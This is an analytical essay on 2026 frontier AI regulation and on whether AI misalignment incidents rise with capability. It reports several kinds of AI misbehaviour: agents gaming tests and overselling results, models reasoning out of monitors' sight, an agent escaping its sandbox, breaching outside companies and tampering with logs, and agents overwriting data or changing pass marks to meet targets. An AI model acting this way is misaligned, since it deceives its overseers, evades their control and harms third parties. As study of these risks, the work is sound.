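Anthropic's framework sets out one way to do this. An agency would review the system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, and could act on any of four grounds:

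- the developer has not completed or published the required documents;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several protections against abuse, such as making the agency go to court and giving developers a quick appeal. Another option is to bar the agency from acting on its own estimate of the risk. If the developer and its evaluator both called a model safe, government scientists who disagreed could not stop it, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal.

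A power to block is also weaker than a requirement to obtain permission. During a 60-day review, a model that needed permission would stay off the market, while a model that the agency could only block could be in use throughout unless the agency obtained an emergency order. Anthropic leaves policymakers to choose how strict to be and suggests they could begin with a lighter approach. Vietnam already requires audits and independent testing of AI systems classed as high-risk, both before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

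Control over release would not have prevented the incidents during testing; for that, the government would need some control over training or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would partly provide this. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it on systems capable of catastrophic harm. National Law Review called the bill a significant escalation. But a shutdown order comes after someone recognises the danger, while a training licence would require the developer to show beforehand that it could contain the model. Amodei says stronger measures like these might become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he doesn't want to adopt them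 yet.

### OpenAI asks for national rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. The requirements would cover only the few laboratories developing the most capable systems. Lehane also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, and acknowledged that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

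OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. It would give much of the work to independent assessors who meet federal standards for competence and security and can handle highly sensitive information. Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he does not say which official could order a company to stop. Anthropic's proposal is more specific on that point.

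His most concrete request would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development broke through that organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems. SB 53 requires no such notice. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to want this too. The Star notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a single national rulebook would make their costs easier to predict. That motive is a reason to judge the rules by their details, though it doesn't make them worse. OpenAI's support for independent assessment will be tested when Congress decides what assessors can see and what happens if they object.

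### Who can audit, and who pays them

Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that build them, and strict independence rules exclude many of the rest. California's legislators seem to have faced this problem. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters, the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit.

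The shortage may be manageable because so few companies need auditing. If eight developers each needed a team of ten, the country would need 80 auditors, or fewer if teams covered several companies. Illinois also left about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. Anthropic proposes public funding for new evaluators and wants a government agency to eventually do the work itself. These are good reasons to expect enough auditors in time, but if a law took effect tomorrow, some auditors would probably be inexperienced.

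Payment is harder to fix because the developer chooses its auditor. Illinois forbids a developer to tie an auditor's fee to the result, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. An auditor that reports serious failures keeps this year's fee, but loses $10 million in future fees if the developer hires someone else for the next five years. Developers also have a strong interest in mild wording. The law firm Cooley warns them that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies.

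Anthropic calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, who would then gain little by pleasing any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted random assignment or pooled funding, so their rules guard better against bribery than against an evaluator's wish to keep a client.

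### What counts as passing

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Those standards cover how to gather evidence and document a conclusion, but they set no limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. Matt Schruers's complaint that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure is therefore fair for audits of whether a model is safe, but it is weaker for audits of whether a company did what it promised. An auditor doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to establish that a company promised six tests and ran four. California's working groups may produce firmer standards, but until then a company that makes vague promises will find an audit easy to pass.

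Testing errors would matter more if models needed government approval, because officials would have to rely on tests that may miss dangers. If 10 of 200 models were dangerous, a test that caught 60% of dangerous models and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones would pass 4 dangerous models and fail 19 safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 4 | 171 | 175 |
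| Blocked | 6 | 19 | 25 |

Approval reduces the share of dangerous models on the market from 5% to about 2.3%. However, 19 of the 25 blocked models are safe, and the four dangerous models that pass now have the government's approval, which may lead customers to take fewer precautions. Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster avoided and the value of the products delayed. Even this poor test might be worth using if one dangerous model could kill millions of people, but if the likely harm were a repairable computer breach, the delays might do more harm than the breach.

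Nobody knows the real error rates of safety tests, and this is the best reason to begin with powers that do not depend on those rates. Three of Anthropic's four grounds for intervention meet that condition, because an agency can tell whether an evaluation took place, whether the evaluator owned shares in the developer, and whether it had enough time to examine the model. Blocking a release on those grounds would force developers to submit to a serious examination without requiring officials to certify that the model is safe. The fourth ground, a finding of significant catastrophic risk, requires judgement and depends most on the quality of the tests.

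## Why misalignment incidents might or might not grow with capability

Many supporters of disclosure laws expect misalignment to get worse as AI improves. That expectation contains three claims, which people often run together:

- more capable models misbehave more often in a given task;
- there are more incidents in total;
- each incident does more harm.

Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026, as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. In Anthropic's view, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients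 in more danger because she is hired for harder climbs and can take them to more remote places.

### Counting incidents

A simple formula shows how incidents can become more common while behaviour improves:

Incidents = number of tasks × chance of misbehaving per task × chance that the misbehaviour takes effect uncaught

The formula includes the last factor because many attempts fail. If an agent tries to open a file it has no permission to read and the computer blocks it, the formula does not count that attempt as an incident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, similarly estimates how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action separately from how likely the attempt is to succeed, since harm requires both.

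Suppose customers give a company's models 1 million tasks in one year and 50 million in a later year, while better training cuts the chance that a model attempts to misbehave on a task from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The number of attempts still rises from 100 to 500. How many of those attempts become incidents depends on the company's monitoring. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

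| | First year | Later year, same monitoring | Later year, better monitoring | Later year, model better at evading monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Chance of misbehaving | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of taking effect uncaught | 20% | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| Incidents | 20 | 100 | 20 | 200 |

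Because the number of tasks grew 50-fold, incidents stay level only if the chance of one per task falls 50-fold. That chance is the probability that the model misbehaves multiplied by the probability that monitoring misses it. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer, the share that monitoring misses must also fall fivefold.

The rates in the example are hypothetical but not unreasonable. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, and most of these attempts came from earlier versions. But a completion is a single response, and a long task may contain hundreds.

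That difference affects the first claim, because models can become safer at each step and still misbehave in a larger share of their tasks. If each step is independent, an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving at each step will misbehave in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks. A successor that is ten times safer per step but takes on 1,000-step tasks will misbehave in about 1% of them.

The formula gives an average, but incidents may not arrive evenly. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead others to do the same. A company might see almost no attempts for a year, then thousands in a week after a software update creates such a situation. A year with few attempts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a workforce of 10,000 different people.

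### Adding the harm of each incident

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a formula that includes severity:

H = εr^t

If the proportion of test tasks in which a model misbehaves halves every year, but the harm from each instance triples, expected harm per task grows by half each year, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. After five years, the model misbehaves 1/32 as often, but each instance does 243 times as much harm, so expected harm per task is about 7.6 times its starting level. If the number of tasks also doubles every year, total expected harm triples each year.

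The halving and the tripling are hypothetical. Fogelson and colleagues give no values for ε or r, and introduce the formula only as a supposition. They use it to show that the choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. A benchmark's misbehaviour score can only run from 0 to 100%, and it may fall steadily towards zero while expected harm, which has no upper limit, keeps rising.

Nobody has a good estimate of the growth factor r. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades severity by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the behaviour. This is useful, but it doesn't measure damage. r probably differs between uses. An agent that deceives its user about a spreadsheet does roughly the same harm however clever it is, whereas an agent with access to a hospital's network could do much more harm if it were better at hacking.

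The number of incidents can fall sharply while the total harm barely changes. If 99 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, a company that prevents 50 of the small ones halves the number of incidents but reduces the total harm by only about 0.5%.

### Why incidents might grow

Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Its paper *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three mechanisms: more capable models may be more likely to turn against their developers, people will use them more and trust them with more, and the models will be better at causing trouble.

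The argument that models will be more likely to turn against their developers as they become more capable has three premises. First, developers detect bad plans partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Second, more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Third, training removes only the misbehaviour that developers detect. If all three are true, training could leave a model that strategically deceives its developer unchanged, which would make misbehaviour more likely to happen and more likely to go uncaught.

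The premise about unwritten reasoning is the least certain. Redwood expects models to generally get better at reasoning without writing it down, but says the relationship between this ability and written reasoning in future systems isn't obvious. It thinks the risk would be substantially lower if models kept reasoning in readable text, and higher if developers adopted designs in which models pass on intermediate thoughts as numbers instead of words. In Anthropic's early tests, Mythos Preview was substantially better than its predecessor at unwritten reasoning, which Anthropic said made hidden strategic thinking more plausible, but the tests found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

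*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that capable models will become committed schemers. The longer the models in its experiments reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became, meaning that the models did nonsensical things instead of steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned aim. If they are right, a model is less likely to carry out a long plan to conceal something. But such accidents can still kill people, and erratic behaviour is hard to predict.

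Redwood's argument about wider use doesn't depend on the models' aims changing. Companies currently limit what AI systems can do and check much of their work, mainly because the systems aren't reliable enough to work unsupervised. As the systems improve, it becomes profitable to run them in large numbers, with more access and fewer checks. In the formula, this raises both the number of tasks and the chance that misbehaviour goes uncaught. More access also means more harm per incident.

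Anthropic saw some of this among its own staff, who used Mythos Preview broadly because it was so reliable, and often gave it more access, with less frequent human involvement, than earlier models had. Anthropic adds that a capable model often completes tasks in ways that are less intuitive to ordinary users, so they are less likely to notice a problem at a glance. *Alignment Risk Update* put the overall risk from the model at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic reached a similar verdict on Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic was judging its own products, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of risk in a model it is selling.

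The wider-use argument is hard to reject on the number of tasks but weaker on supervision, because customers can keep expensive checks where mistakes would be serious. A bank could let an agent draft thousands of reports unsupervised and still require a person to approve every payment. Banks may drop that requirement under competitive pressure, but they could restore it after a few costly incidents.

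Redwood's remaining mechanism is that more capable models are more likely to succeed at harmful actions and can do more damage, even if they attempt such actions no more often than weaker models. A weak model that tried to sabotage a company's computer security would probably fail, and somebody would notice. A stronger one could do it slowly enough to escape attention, or start an unauthorised copy of itself outside the company's control. Taking power from people altogether would be much harder, and Redwood says a model would need to be very capable to do it even if its developer were as reckless as possible.

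The essay gives rough guesses of how fast the danger grows, expressed as equivalent chances of an AI takeover. These guesses assume the developer makes no specific effort against hidden misalignment.

| What the AI can do | Risk as bad as this chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Triple the pace of AI research and development | 0.25% |
| Multiply that pace by ten | about 5% |
| Fully automate AI research and development | 25% |

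The estimated danger rises 20-fold between the first two rows, so a developer that found little to worry about at one level could be badly wrong to expect the same at the next. The estimates are one author's, and the essay calls them very uncertain. They combine all three mechanisms and cannot be used to predict how many incidents will occur.

### Better ways to exploit flawed goals

Incidents might also grow with capability because of how developers train models. A developer cannot directly reward what it wants, such as working software, so it rewards something it can measure, such as passing a set of automated tests. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A more capable model can find more ways to score well without doing the work, for example by editing the tests. If this habit carries over into ordinary use, the model will misbehave more often per task.

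Few people dispute that the measurements are flawed. Anthropic says it found and fixed many faults in the training exercises for Mythos Preview but missed some until the model had already trained on them. It is less certain that a model's behaviour in training predicts its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic's staff saw the model cheating in training and could not tell how the behaviour would generalise.

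It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Suppose a programming agent is asked to repair a payment system. A weak agent that can neither make the repair nor find the tests will fail without cheating. A somewhat better one may find the tests and edit them, while a still better one can make the repair. On any fixed task, cheating might therefore rise and then fall as models improve. But customers don't keep giving better models the same tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that misbehaviour is more common when people push models close to the limits of their abilities. If people always do that, each new model could cheat about as often as the last, on harder and more valuable work.

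That essay, based mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that oversell their results, stop early and claim to have finished, and cheat on very difficult tasks without clearly saying so. It attributes this mainly to training on tasks that are hard to grade, which can reward work that looks good. The author doesn't think these models have coherent hostile goals. He warns that his use is unusual, because he often gives the models very large, hard-to-check projects and lets them run for a long time on their own.

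### Why they might not grow

More capable models are better at inferring what users want, which should reduce misbehaviour per task. A user who asks an agent to "get these tests passing by tonight" wants working software and would be angry to find that the agent had deleted the tests. A model that can infer this should be less likely to take the instruction literally, and one that can predict the consequences of a shortcut is better able to avoid it.

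However, this argument applies more directly to errors than to misalignment incidents, in which the system knowingly crosses a limit. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found that it often recognised an action as a violation while taking it, so better understanding was not enough to prevent those cases. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that the larger model behaved worse in one model family and better in another, and argues that capability can strengthen either the pursuit of a target or the recognition of an ethical limit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no correlation between models' capability and their rates of misalignment in simulated business dealings.

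Training and monitoring also improve. A developer that sees a model concealing what it did can change the training and watch for the same behaviour in the next version. Anthropic did this several times with Mythos Preview. All the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved. Better training makes misbehaviour less likely and better monitoring catches more of it, so together they could offset a large increase in use.

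Progress of this kind is not automatic. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour, and found in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Monitoring also has to keep up with models that may be getting better at evading it.

One argument that incidents might not grow with capability is that customers will punish unruly products. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains or switches to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the fault. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* finds that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, but still concludes that the risk grows with capability. In April 2026 Redwood estimated about a 70% chance that the specific faults it described would be greatly reduced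 within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated.

Market pressure works best on faults that customers notice. Redwood is sceptical that it will fix faults that are hard to measure, and thinks similar misbehaviour is very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to check. A customer who receives a confident but incomplete scientific analysis may be satisfied with it. Customers also rarely suffer when a model harms somebody else, so an agent that breaks into another company's server to finish a job on time may please the person who assigned it. The market could therefore substantially reduce misbehaviour per task while barely reducing the most harmful kinds.

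Some optimists go further and argue that "intent alignment", in which a model tries to do what its developer intends, is basically happening already. They reason that models learn from their training text what people consider good and bad, and that later training can easily steer them towards the good. In their view, models have been under increasing pressure to score well, yet have become better at following intentions instead of developing strange aims of their own. A well-behaved model can then help to supervise the next one. Optimists add that today's models are not skilful enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, so somebody would have noticed any plotting.

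This view has real support. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary for CSIS, Musheno writes that current studies have not shown deployed frontier models to have lasting goals incompatible with human safety or control. But he adds that models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. Redwood's complaints about overselling also count against the claim that models reliably do what their developers intend, even if none of them describes a plot.

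The optimists' argument from a lack of evidence will also weaken as models improve. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, points out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview has the incentive and the ability to appear aligned, whether or not it is. If a future model could reason well without writing anything down, the absence of warning signs in its written reasoning would be weak evidence that it was aligned. Even if intent alignment continues, it lowers only the chance that a model misbehaves on a given task. A very well-behaved model can still cause more incidents than a badly behaved one if it is used for enough more tasks.

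The case that each incident will do more harm is the strongest of the three, because a more capable model with more access can do more damage even if these counterarguments are right. The total number of incidents seems likely to rise if use keeps growing quickly, but good monitoring could prevent that. It is much less clear whether models will misbehave more often per task, and the answer may differ between easy and difficult work.

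### What each answer would mean for a disclosure law

If models misbehave more often per task as they improve, system cards should show it, provided the tests are realistic. That would strengthen the case for mandatory publication, since developers would have worse results to report with each model. If the rate keeps falling, companies will be happy to advertise it, and requiring them to publish that result adds less.

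If incidents rise mainly because people use AI more, a system card can be accurate and still mislead. The company in the example could truthfully report that its model was ten times less likely to misbehave, even as incidents rose from 20 to 100 in a year. Lawmakers would need incident counts and some idea of how many tasks the models had performed. California's SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, a category so narrow that most of the 100 would probably go unreported, and it requires neither total incident counts nor task counts. A legislature worried about totals could require developers to file regular counts of lesser incidents, perhaps confidentially, since companies may consider their usage figures commercial secrets.

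The number of attempts that monitors caught would be useful too. Suppose a company reports 50 incidents one year and 25 the next. Its models may have behaved better, or they may have become better at avoiding detection. A regulator would have a much better chance of telling which if it also knew how often monitors caught planted examples of misbehaviour.

If incidents become more harmful, the state will need information earlier, because it can't wait for a trend to appear in the reports when one event could cause a catastrophe. Near misses and internal use would then become more important. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent and found no reason to hold it back, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The system card described that behaviour, but SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to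 tell the public about the incidents before release. People who expect severity to grow quickly therefore have good reason to want independent evaluators inside companies, or a government power to stop a model, in addition to publication.

Whether misalignment incidents grow with capability also affects which developers a law should cover. Fogelson and colleagues argue that better chips and algorithms may eventually let developers with small budgets match today's most dangerous abilities. If a single badly aligned model could cause a disaster, the least careful developer matters more than the average one. That developer might train its model with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 would not apply to it at all.

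If none of the three claims is true, the parts of a disclosure law that deal with misalignment will do little except reassure people. The duties on biological weapons and cyberattacks would still be useful because they also address misuse. Several years of low, independently checked incident counts would give legislators a better reason than they have now to drop the misalignment duties.

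## What incident records and experiments show so far

Nobody yet publishes independently checked counts of misalignment incidents. The closest substitute is METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which listed 44 cases before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In each case, an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

### METR's catalogue

METR began the list for a report on frontier AI risk in February and March 2026 and adds cases as it finds them. Of the 44 cases so far, 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post), 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so most of the cases would count as misalignment incidents.

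In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts an example from METR's work in which a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. In five of the 44 cases, the agent's concealment could have fooled a user who took a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

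Anthropic's system cards supplied 13 cases for Claude Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. These differences may only reflect which cards describe incidents in detail, rather than misbehaviour rising with capability. Developers that don't report their incidents are missing from this part of the list. METR also chose its own 18 cases because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

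### Why the counts do not give a rate

Researchers searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold. The incidents make up about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this rate can't be applied to all AI conversations because people tend to post the strange ones.

The 4.9-fold rise could have occurred whether AI agents misbehaved more or less often per task, because it also depends on how much people used them and how readily they posted bad experiences. Misbehaviour per task rose about 1.6-fold if use doubled and people became one and a half times as likely to post, but fell by about 18% if use tripled and people became twice as likely to post.

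Even if we knew how many tasks the agents performed, a change in the incident rate could come from the models or from the tasks, because people switched to newer models during those months and may have given them harder work. There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which a cataloguer could reasonably record as one incident or 700.

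### The main cases of 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI also found that its models had got into accounts at other services, but saw no evidence of broader harm to those providers.

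METR and Redwood Research then investigated how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to make the test's scoring program accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments found a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

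This was a misalignment incident even though it began in a test, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not checking whether the models would give in to a staged temptation. It was also worse than anything METR had catalogued, because it harmed an outside company and the agents at least attempted the kind of log tampering that METR had not seen any agent carry out effectively.

Other cases soon became public:

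- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.
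- Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, and Meta disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems, as Mission Local notes.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent running on Mythos 5 had created fake online identities and put pressure on a maintainer of a real open-source project while trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American adds that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a couple of unsanctioned actions too.

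Companies may have disclosed so many incidents in one summer because they had started looking for them, rather than because misbehaviour suddenly increased. Anthropic announced its breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, but the breaches went back to April. Several of the cases also came from cybersecurity tests in which a developer or evaluator had told a model to attack something. They are good evidence of how models behave in that setting, but much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when preparing a company's accounts.

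### Whether California's law required a report

Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, three require actual harm, and the Hugging Face case falls outside all three.

| Reportable under SB 53 | What happened in July | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results | No public account mentions an injury | No |
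| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The models carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents tried to trick the scoring program and tamper with logs | Arguable |

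The models must meet several conditions to fall into the deception category. When Arnold and Llerena examined the case in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators' later finding about the logs makes deception much easier to establish.

KQED reported that the law's exception for evaluations "designed to elicit" deception covers the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. The broader reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost any deception that happened during a test of something else.

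The remaining condition is that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since the incident caused little financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury. A regulator could answer that the legal test is what the behaviour shows about risk, and that hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company is substantial evidence of increased risk. No court has decided the question.

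The state took the narrower view of what must be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The investigators published their findings about the logs more than two weeks later. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed.

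It is unclear whether OpenAI sent the state a report anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could mean a formal report or a phone call. The public cannot request any such report because the law keeps incident reports confidential.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers should report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, whether or not anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German website either. If California keeps this interpretation, its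 first annual summary could show no critical safety incidents for a year in which developers disclosed several break-ins.

### Erratic and consistent failures

An experiment can hold the task fixed and change the model, which an incident record cannot. Hägele and colleagues used this to ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

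Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes between them. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. It ranges from 0, when every failure is the same, to 1, when the failures have nothing in common.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, although that trend was noisy.

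Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can score higher while making fewer erratic mistakes. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.50, of which 0.20 is variance, and a larger one has a total error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance. The larger model's error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 40% for the small model, even though its variance is 40% lower.

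Averaging several answers makes erratic mistakes rarer. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. However, an agent cannot average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Most of these tasks measured mistakes rather than knowing violations. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear goals, but they expect consistent failure to dominate as capability grows if developers train models towards badly chosen goals. The study is therefore more informative about what failures will look like than about how many incidents to expect. Its commercial models all date from 2025.

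### Breaking rules to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* comes closer to real misalignment. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, a set of rules and a performance target that is hard to reach honestly. In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs 50 eligible patients a day. Only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. One model called those 25 results data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them.

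The researchers ran each scenario twice, once ordering the agent to reach the target and once only stating the target. A panel of AI models then judged whether the agent had intentionally broken the rules. Among 12 models, the violation rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Of the 11 models that broke rules, seven afterwards judged at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical.

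The researchers also compared a smaller and a larger model in two families, using 80 pairs of runs for each.

| Family | Smaller model's violation rate | Larger model's violation rate | Only the larger broke the rules | Only the smaller broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen3.6 | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 pair | 13 pairs |

In one gpt-oss scenario, the agent had to grade students and reach a pass rate of at least 85%. The smaller model ran the grading program and got the true pass rate, 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until every student passed. In a Qwen3.6 scenario, the smaller model tried to meet a cost target by leaving out an expensive scan that a patient with severe abdominal pain might need. The larger one included the scan and missed the target.

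The evidence that scale does harm is weaker than the evidence that it helps. If size made no difference and the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as the 10 to 4 deterioration in gpt-oss would still occur about 18% of the time, so that result could easily be luck. The 13 to 1 improvement in Qwen3.6 is hard to put down to luck, because a split that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

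Newer models had lower violation rates than older ones in five of nine product families and higher rates in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

Small changes in the setting mattered as much as the choice of model. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they checked statistics for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did nearly the same work for a grant renewal. A benchmark with a different mix of scenarios might therefore rank the models differently.

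The researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Opus 4.7, for example, broke no rules in 80 runs, but METR's catalogue lists seven incidents involving it, and it was one of the models in Anthropic's three breaches. Even with zero violations across 40 scenarios, its true failure rate on similar scenarios could be as high as 8.8%.

### Size and harmful training

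A developer can also accidentally make a model misbehave by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrow task. Earlier researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave violent or deceitful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

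In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The difference between the two copies' scores measures the effect of the insecure code, apart from any damage that fine-tuning does in general.

Larger models tended to show a larger gap. The correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 across the 13 models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Size accounted for about 45% of the variation in the gap. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

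The result for code depends on a few very large models. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, so part of the effect may depend on how much room a model had to get worse.

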